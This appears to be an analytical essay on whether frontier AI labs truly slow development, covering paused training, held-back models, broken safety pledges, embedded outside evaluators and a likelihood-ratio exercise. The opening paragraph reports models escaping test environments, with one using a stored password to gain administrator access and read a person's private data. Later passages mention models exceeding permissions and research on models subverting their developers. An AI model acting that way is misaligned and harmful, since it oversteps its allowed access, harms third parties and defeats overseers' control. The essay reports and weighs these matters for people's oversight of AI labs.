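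Four of Anthropic's models also got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A mistake in tests run with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. One early model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to someone else's system, where it changed settings and read a person's private data.

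Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks. Only pausing the environments clearly counts as slowing capabilities down, because stopping a safety test delays a model only if the company refuses to continue without the result.

### Finished models kept off the market

Anthropic's longest delay came well before Amodei called for pacing. Amodei said the company had planned to release its Mythos model in February but kept it from the general public for four months while it built protections against misuse (*Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, 2026). Mythos could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic wanted the people who maintain that software to fix them before attackers had the same tool.

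Anthropic partly lifted the hold on Mythos in April, giving access to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, as Zvi recounts in *Claude Mythos #2*. They shared $100 million in free credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic therefore gave up the mass market for Mythos but not all of the revenue. The public got Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June.

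In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as quoted by Tech Trenches. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because labs recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale. The partners can confirm the period from April onwards, but only Anthropic can confirm the original February date.

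The delay is strong evidence that Anthropic will give up sales to prevent hacking, but much weaker evidence that it will slow down building its next model, because the company could still use Mythos internally while the public waited.

The delay also protected the public less than Anthropic intended. An unauthorised group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Freedom Bunker.

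Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its permissions. Cancelling a launch over a bad test result is close to what safety advocates have asked labs to do since 2023. OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and the cancellation would cost it less if a better-behaved successor soon followed.

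A lab can make a real sacrifice for safety and still refuse to coordinate, so a delay is not necessarily a sign of support for a common slowdown. Zuckerberg, who sees no need for a common slowdown, said in September that Meta had put off a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He could cite the delay as proof that companies can police themselves.

Anthropic's newest hold delays the general release of some frontier models until its classifiers, the programs that flag misuse, improve. Amodei announced it on 30 November, three weeks after the company launched two models. Anthropic had not published release dates for the held models, so customers can't tell how long the delay is.

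### What the companies released anyway

Products kept arriving throughout the autumn:

- Early September: OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.
- 22 September: Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later.
- Mid-October to 18 November: Google released four Gemini 4 models, ending with Gemini 4 Neon.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with Mythos limited to vetted organisations.

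OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol two days into its September pause. Customers who saw only the product news would not have known that the company had stopped training its best models. Work on a model finishes well before its launch, so a pause in training affects product releases months later, if at all.

Freedom Bunker reports that Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." That is a fair answer, since the September essay had not promised to stop releases, and Anthropic's two autumn launches broke no promise. But the essay had also said that labs must slow the rate at which models improve, and two launches only 48 days apart didn't look much like restraint.

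Google released more of these models than any other company on the list, although Hassabis had backed the call for pacing. Google says Neon ranks first among coding agents on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. If the ranking is right, Anthropic's competitors kept advancing while it slowed down.

### Whether the training delay was real

The six-week delay is harder to check than a cancelled launch because, as Tech Trenches objected, outsiders never saw the original schedule. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage from Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, Anthropic would have given a safety reason for a gap it had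 already planned.

A critic on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then presenting the failure as "heroic moral restraint".

Anthropic told investors in the prospectus it made public on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The company also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, NDTV reports.

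A false prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure is much better evidence than a blog post. It persuaded even the programmer behind Tech Trenches that Anthropic had moved something. Anthropic disclosed the delay before November, when pretraining was supposed to begin, so it didn't invent the safety explanation after missing the start date. It might have known in October that it would be late for other reasons, but giving investors the wrong reason would have been a legal risk.

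The prospectus supports less than the essay claims. According to NDTV, the reason Anthropic gave for the delay in October was protection against theft, and a month later Amodei added better alignment. Even a company with no interest in AI safety would want to protect its weights, because a competitor or a foreign government could otherwise steal a product that cost it billions. If the prospectus is entirely accurate, it shows that Anthropic delayed a training run for security, but not that it did so to slow AI down.

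Another LessWrong reader thought a fake delay would be too risky, because an employee would expose it. That seems right for an outright lie, because staff at Anthropic have resigned and criticised the company in public this year, and many people must know when a major training run starts. An employee would find it harder to expose an exaggeration, such as a claim that a delay was entirely for safety when half the reason was convenience.

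### Safety or a shortage of chips

Companies also slow down because they run out of computing power. In September OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month Pro plan to save capacity for existing customers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The same week, Altman told staff at a company meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with other labs. OpenAI was open about the reason for the sign-up freeze, but a lab short of chips could be tempted to present a slowdown caused by the shortage as caution.

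Some observers suspected that Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it was short of compute. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked in April whether talk of danger was "a cover story for a lack of compute". A shortage would explain why Anthropic served only about 50 partners. It explains the choice of partners less well, since a company rationing an expensive model for profit would sell it to whoever paid most, and Anthropic favoured organisations that maintain critical software and gave them free use. Anthropic may have thought Mythos dangerous and also been relieved not to have to serve millions of people at once.

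The same question applies to the January date for pretraining. Anthropic has agreed to rent a large amount of computing power from SpaceXAI and did not expect to have all of it until December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). From then on, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month. A company waiting for that many chips might have preferred to start its biggest run in January anyway. But some of the capacity was arriving earlier, Anthropic also rents from other suppliers, and there is no public evidence that the next model needs the SpaceXAI chips. The timing justifies little more than asking Anthropic's evaluators about the original plan.

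If chip availability did determine the date, Anthropic lost almost nothing from the delay. Otherwise, it had to find another use for the computing power it had set aside for pretraining, such as serving customers or improving existing models.

### What six weeks is worth

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are so close together. If Anthropic is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up 46% of the lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead.

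The delay can also be converted into capability. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimates that the best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. Six weeks of progress at that rate is

14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points, or 15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

By the same method, OpenAI's 25 days of paused training come to about one point. The four-month wait for Mythos comes to nearly five, although it delayed public access rather than what Anthropic could build.

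These figures are upper bounds, because they assume that all progress stops during a delay and then resumes from the same place. Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay. Its researchers can spend the six weeks finding better training methods and use them in the postponed run, which would then produce a better model than the November run would have. They can also keep improving models that are already pretrained. If half of the usual progress comes from work like this, Anthropic would fall behind by only 0.8 points, or three weeks, which is 23% of a three-month lead.

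Progress may also have become faster than the index's past trend suggests. According to Tech Trenches, METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the index sped up as much, the upper bound for six weeks would be roughly 3.2 to 3.5 points. But METR measured one kind of task at one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

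The delay's effect on Anthropic's position also depends on its rivals. One LessWrong reader pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount this autumn. The two companies stopped different stages of work, so one delay can't be subtracted from the other, but Anthropic loses less ground by waiting when its main competitor has also just lost several weeks. Google released four models in the meantime, so Anthropic had no similar offset against it.

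The cost can also be roughly estimated in dollars. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the previous three months, according to Zvi. If all of that growth came from new models and the delay pushed every future sale back by six weeks, revenue on any given date would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.6 billion lower in a quarter of that size. The true cost is probably far smaller because existing models keep attracting customers, and Anthropic would lose no revenue until the next model was due.

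Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before its IPO raised more. It can afford a six-week delay, so the delay doesn't show what the company would do if restraint threatened its survival. An insincere company with that much money might also have accepted the cost of the delay to look responsible.

### People and computing power moved to safety

By the time of the November essay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others are now following them, including some senior team leaders.

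A hundred people is about 2% of the company's employees, but it must be a larger share of its researchers, since the total includes sales, legal and office staff. Senior pretraining engineers are also very hard to replace, so the transfers might slow Anthropic's capabilities work more than the six-week delay does, and for longer. The upper bounds above would also overestimate by less, because fewer people are left to continue research during the delay.

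Some of the work these people are joining also benefits Anthropic commercially. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It plans to move more research into similar clusters to protect its trade secrets. The commercial benefit of alignment work is less obvious, but it also helps sales.

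OpenAI now has automated systems watch its capable models for break-ins, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards whenever the models use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. In August it estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. A few weeks later it was turning away people who wanted to pay $200 a month because it didn't have enough capacity. OpenAI could have used the monitoring chips to serve them.

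Altman acknowledged in September that such measures would slow progress and called them "well worth this cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He said OpenAI also writes a safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Unlike an 11-day pause, these measures slow OpenAI with every large run. They also give it a lasting reason to want the same rules for its competitors, who can otherwise train without the delay.

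## Whether earlier promises were kept

Amodei asked readers in November to judge Anthropic partly by its past. The company had made many mistakes, Amodei wrote, but its track record "validates the overall strategy". All the labs have made earlier promises, some of which became hard to keep long after the public praise for them had faded.

A company may break a promise because circumstances have changed and keeping it would no longer do any good. Or its leaders may have meant it but never given anyone the budget, deadline or authority to carry it out, which is a weakness in the institution. Or the company may never have intended to keep the promise.

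Outsiders can look for signs of why a company broke a promise. If its circumstances really changed, it can point to something it couldn't have foreseen and announce the change before benefiting from it. If the institution was weak, people inside often complain that they asked for what the leaders had promised and didn't get it. Silence is a worse sign, and so is a new definition that appears just before the old one would have delayed a product. These signs are rough guides, since a company can prepare a good excuse in advance.

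### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). An ASL-2 model might describe how to build a biological weapon, but no more usefully than a search engine. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one, so it needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became dangerous faster than it could add the matching safeguards. Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who later backed Coxon's warning, defended such policies that October in the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*.

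Amodei kept the promise in February 2025, though the policy delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only days. Days before the release, senior safety staff warned him that people might use the model to help create bioweapons, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. Staff offered to finish the extra tests in 72 hours without sleep, but Amodei told them to take longer and do the job properly. After almost a week, they decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the delay "painful".

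Anthropic was less careful with another part of the policy. It had promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", including tests that would warn when a model was approaching ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having published those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic did have broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 by then, and it had disclosed the change, though in a marked-up document rather than in its main list of revisions. That is a poor way to tell the public, but a company acting in bad faith would probably not have published the document.

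Over the same years, Anthropic made it easier to get out of its promise to pause. In 2023 it expected to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024 it said it might lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to admit the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

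Anthropic dropped the general promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. It now promises to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. Amodei says the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new promise will seldom apply unless a few months counts as a significant lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't rule out a danger, but didn't produce evidence strong enough to persuade others. It added that the US government had turned against regulation, and that a private company probably couldn't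 reach the highest security standards without government help.

Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold, despite its faults, would have triggered one. Zvi treated the revision as a question of trust, since outsiders have less reason to rely on a company's next promise after it has dropped its best-known one.

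Some of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause are stronger than others. In 2023 it could not easily have predicted how hostile Washington would become, and it learned how unclear test results would be only by testing models. But it already knew about the competition, which was part of its pitch to investors that year. It made the promise even though a pause was always going to be hardest to carry out in a close race, and it withdrew the promise when the race was close.

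Anthropic openly announced in February that it was giving up its promise to hold back dangerous models, and it doesn't seem to have been clearing the way for a particular launch. By Amodei's account, the company decided that same month not to release Mythos to the public. Since it was still willing to hold back a dangerous model, dropping the promise suggests that its leaders wanted to decide for themselves when to do so. That may work well under the present leaders, but rivals can't rely on their discretion as they could on a rule.

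### What Anthropic offered instead

Version 3.0 relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic publishes its case that the danger from its models is low. In a February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research was very low. METR reviewed that argument and, in its first verdict in May, said it did not think the report adequately supported the conclusion (METR, 2026).

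In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But METR, which had also seen a private version of the report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

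Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' findings to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Zvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says he wasn't surprised. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its own policy.

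Anthropic delivered the reports and let outsiders criticise them in public. It also gave METR the private version, which a company trying to hide its speed wouldn't have done. But Anthropic still decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and its public estimate erred in the company's favour.

### OpenAI's charter and its 20%

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it had no products to sell. It promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said a typical trigger for the promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

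Taken literally, this promise commits OpenAI to letting a rival win. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was. The promise also applies only if OpenAI is behind, and the leading labs keep overtaking one another. Amodei has for some time expected very powerful AI within a couple of years, and Anthropic presents itself as the careful lab, so it is at least reasonable to ask whether the condition has nearly been met. OpenAI has never announced that it has, and it has kept competing with Anthropic for customers, staff and investors.

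It is hard to call that a breach, because the promise's trigger is so vague. The promise came closest to being tested in November 2023, when the directors who had just fired Altman approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as Reuters reported at the time. The companies did not merge, and Altman was back within days. Directors would normally be the people to invoke such a promise, but after that week it was doubtful whether any OpenAI board could have made the company keep it.

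OpenAI's promise about computing power was far easier to measure. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

The words "so far" made this promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and tripled its supply every year, it would have 2,700 units by July 2026. If the team had kept a steady 20 units, its share would have fallen from 20% to 0.7%.

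Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the promised 20% of computing power. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

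Demand for ChatGPT made chips scarce, but ChatGPT was already a huge success when OpenAI made the promise, so the scarcity doesn't explain the shortfall well. OpenAI put a co-founder in charge of the team, which suggests that its leaders were serious at first. The team then had to compete for chips with people whose work brought in money, and apparently nobody had the authority to reserve its share. OpenAI seems to have lacked the means to hold itself to the promise rather than the intention to keep it, but that charitable explanation is harder to believe because OpenAI didn't say publicly that it was missing the target.

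### A clause for when rivals misbehave

In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety rules before it needed one. Its revised Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards a dangerous model must have, allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the real-world risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

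There is no well-known case of OpenAI using this clause, so it can't count as a broken promise. Including the clause is arguably more honest than making an unconditional commitment and abandoning it under pressure, because rivals and customers can read the exception in advance.

A promise that lets a lab relax its safeguards when a competitor is careless is weaker when several labs make it. Suppose a careless lab's release creates a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each additional lab that relaxes its safeguards adds one percentage point. If four labs do this, the risk rises to 9%, though each can say that its own contribution is small. Requiring each of them to stay a little safer than the worst lab limits the damage, but the worst lab still sets the standard for the others.

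### Google's late safety report

Publishing a safety report is a small burden for a company, unless it has to delay a launch to finish the report. At the White House in July 2023, Google and six other companies promised to publish reports on all significant new model releases, including the safety tests they had carried out. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also signed commitments to be open about how it assesses and manages serious risks.

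On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, without a report. It described the release as experimental and said documentation would follow. On 16 April it published a six-page model card (a summary of a model's abilities, limits and tests), which critics said gave little detail on dangerous capabilities. Google published more detail later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

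Google's defence depends on calling the release "experimental". The public could use the model within days, so any danger in it would have reached them regardless of the label. It is reasonable to test an unfinished product on some users, but if a company can postpone its safety report by choosing that label, it doesn't have to keep its promise when it is in a hurry.

Still, a company that wanted to hide bad results would probably not have published them three weeks later. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks at around the same time. That fits a company that had given the paperwork too low a priority and corrected itself after criticism. Such delays matter for a slowdown, because a rival could lose three weeks waiting for proof of compliance.

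### Musk's signature

Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March. He announced the company in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Musk didn't clearly violate the letter, though hypocrisy is an obvious charge. The letter covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, and by xAI's own tests the first Grok was weaker. The six-month pause would also have ended in September. But the pause he asked for would have stopped OpenAI's next model while leaving a new company free to hire, buy chips and catch up.

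In July 2023, Musk told listeners on Twitter that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so he would build it himself and try to do so well. He would have acted the same way whether he sincerely believed this or wanted to delay his competitors, so his signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of whether he would accept a slowdown that hurt xAI. His support for California's SB 1047 the next year is better evidence, because by then he owned a lab that the bill would have covered.

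### How sixteen companies scored

Stories about single promises can mislead, since critics remember the broken ones. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to be systematic in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They graded 16 companies' public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide for each of the eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden White House, starting in July 2023. The commitments covered subjects such as outside testing, security, public reporting and labelling AI-made content.

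The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54%.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights, not that it left them unguarded. Some firms may protect their weights well but keep quiet about how, for fear of helping thieves. Companies also score higher for writing things down. OpenAI could finish first a year after Leike complained about computing power because the 20% promise was not among the White House commitments. xAI had not signed those commitments, so it got no score.

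The study is most useful for showing that, two years after the promises, outsiders with time and a good method often couldn't tell whether companies had kept them. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify.

### Putting evaluators inside

Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators was meant to solve this problem. Anthropic had announced a similar plan in March 2023 to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. METR later said that in its early work with labs it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

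The companies acted faster on the new promise. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, 65 days after Altman pledged to do the same as Anthropic.

| Lab and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
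| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six staff with company hardware and office space | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic: Accenture's Faculty | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and whether models behave as intended | Early stage; Anthropic pays for the work |
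| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions; staff remarks need its confirmation or independent proof |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far | Narrower than METR proposed; a second assessment is not yet settled |
| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
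| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the promise. Its staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and the company can't veto their conclusions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR may also challenge a redaction in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic seems to have conceded a lot in the negotiations, since Reuters had reported that same week that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

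Anthropic can remove the evidence for its evaluators' opinions, even though it can't stop them giving those opinions. A French headline therefore went a little too far when Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, announced that the company would not be able to silence them. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. It allowed METR only to describe, in a table, which kinds of evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

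That assessment began before the September pledge, and McCandlish calls it separate. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he admits that Anthropic "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious argument for anyone who wants the industry to slow down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

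Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet it pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. The American Conservative reported a $1 billion payment to Accenture, but Tom's Guide says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. METR accepts donations but no fees from the labs, although they give it free use of their models.

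### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's evaluators are credible and will study important subjects. For example, Apollo will test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unflattering. If it refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal.

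But these are short projects on agreed subjects, whereas Altman had promised access like an employee's. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to study internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. OpenAI presented the scheme as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

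Relations between OpenAI's staff and outside evaluators had already worsened. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that in his last week he saw auditors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that nobody could tell him why this was necessary given Altman's public commitment. All three researchers see the November agreements as a retreat.

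People who have just lost their jobs have a grievance, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for dismissing them. But the evidence for the limits on access doesn't depend on their word, since OpenAI and the evaluators published many of those limits. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs this way may also hesitate to answer an evaluator's question.

Zvi blames intellectual property for much of the shortfall at both companies. Even a well-meaning lab has secrets to protect and finds real access expensive and annoying. That explanation is sensible, but the labs had the same secrets in September, so it isn't a change in circumstances. Altman endorsed Amodei's idea within hours, and his lawyers and security staff quite possibly worked out only later what it would involve. In that case OpenAI should widen the access as it gains experience. It says it intends to give Transluce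 broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027, including information on how test results affect its model release decisions. If the later contracts are as narrow as the first ones, inexperience will no longer explain the limits.

Even with better access, evaluators could not check every promise. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies seldom make precise claims about safety and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator with the right logs could check whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model in capabilities research, but there is no comparable test for whether its safety work has progressed enough by January to start pretraining again.

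## Weighing the evidence and what to watch

Anthropic delayed a training run, but it also withdrew its best-known promise to pause. Its leader turned down a legal shield, while its lobbyists circulated a softer bill. You can weigh these facts together without settling anyone's motive by asking only whether the company would slow down under an agreement that outsiders could verify. A company that fears the technology, likes the praise and hopes to keep its lead might well do so for all three reasons.

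### How far one act should move you

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one answer over another. Here it is

probability of the observation if the company would slow ÷ probability of the observation if it would not.

A ratio above 1 counts in the company's favour, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 tells you nothing.

The ratios apply to odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75% chance is 3 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each observation gives the new odds, and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the probability.

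The numbers in this example are illustrative. Nobody can measure the real ones because no lab has faced a verified agreement to slow down, so you can substitute your own estimates. The actions in the example are roughly Anthropic's.

| Observation | If it would slow | If it would not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly endorses a slowdown | 88% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Reports its own delay | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
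| Opposes legal protections that would favour it | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| Withdraws a pledge to pause | 30% | 50% | 0.6 |
| Keeps its release schedule unchanged | 63% | 90% | 0.7 |

The endorsement gets a ratio close to 1 because it was easy to give. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed all of Amodei's plan. Opposing legal protections gets the highest ratio because a company that cared only about profit would have good reason to want them. The release schedule counts only mildly against Anthropic, since a company waiting for its rivals to slow would also keep selling.

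Starting at even odds, the calculation is

1 × 1.1 × 1.5 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 1.386, and 1.386 ÷ 2.386 ≈ 58%.

Five observations have moved the estimate by only eight points because they partly cancel out. Changing a single disputed ratio can reverse that shift. If you think Amodei gave up nothing by rejecting a liability shield in an essay, you might give that observation a ratio of 1, which lowers the estimate to 41%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 25% would end at 32%, and someone who began at 75% would end at 81%, so they would still disagree almost as much as before.

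Verification would do much more. Suppose that 30 of every 100 willing companies report a delay, and that 24 of those delays are real. Among 100 unwilling companies, 20 report a delay and only 6 are real. If outsiders confirm that a delay is real, the ratio is 24 to 6, or 4. It replaces the 1.5, because it concerns the same delay. The odds become

1.1 × 4 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 3.696, and 3.696 ÷ 4.696 ≈ 79%.

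If the outsiders find that nothing was delayed, the ratio is 6 to 14, or about 0.43, and the probability drops to 28%. A company that did delay something therefore has a lot to gain from letting people check. Refusing is a mildly bad sign, though the company may only be protecting secrets.

### Counting one fact several times

You can multiply ratios like this only if each observation adds information that the others don't contain. Anthropic's training delay appeared in its prospectus, in Amodei's essay and in many news reports. An admirer who counts those as three delays, at 1.5 each, gets 76%. A critic can make the same mistake with product launches. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 all came out on schedule, and counting each at 0.7 lowers the answer to 40%. The two estimates differ by 36 points even though they use the same facts.

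We can avoid this by asking how surprising each new observation is given the earlier ones. Once the prospectus had disclosed a delay, newspapers were going to report it whatever Anthropic's intentions were, so the reports deserve a ratio of about 1. The prospectus does add some evidence beyond the essay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Together, the essay and the prospectus might be worth 1.8, less than the 2.25 we would get by counting two separate delays.

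Other overlaps are easier to miss. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's first essay within nine hours, and each endorsement made the next one easier, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence. The later pretraining, the staff transfers and the hold on releases probably came from one set of decisions. Evidence against sincerity can overlap too. Fear of falling behind could explain both the withdrawn pledge and the unchanged release schedule. If those two together deserve a likelihood ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.42, the 58% estimate rises to 62%.

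The result for Anthropic doesn't automatically apply to its rivals. For Google, two items from the same list apply, an endorsement (1.1) and an unchanged schedule (0.7), which together give 44%. That is slightly below Anthropic's figure but is based on much less evidence, because Google hasn't announced a comparable delay or withdrawn a pledge like Anthropic's. A fuller calculation would also include Google's work on a shared standards body.

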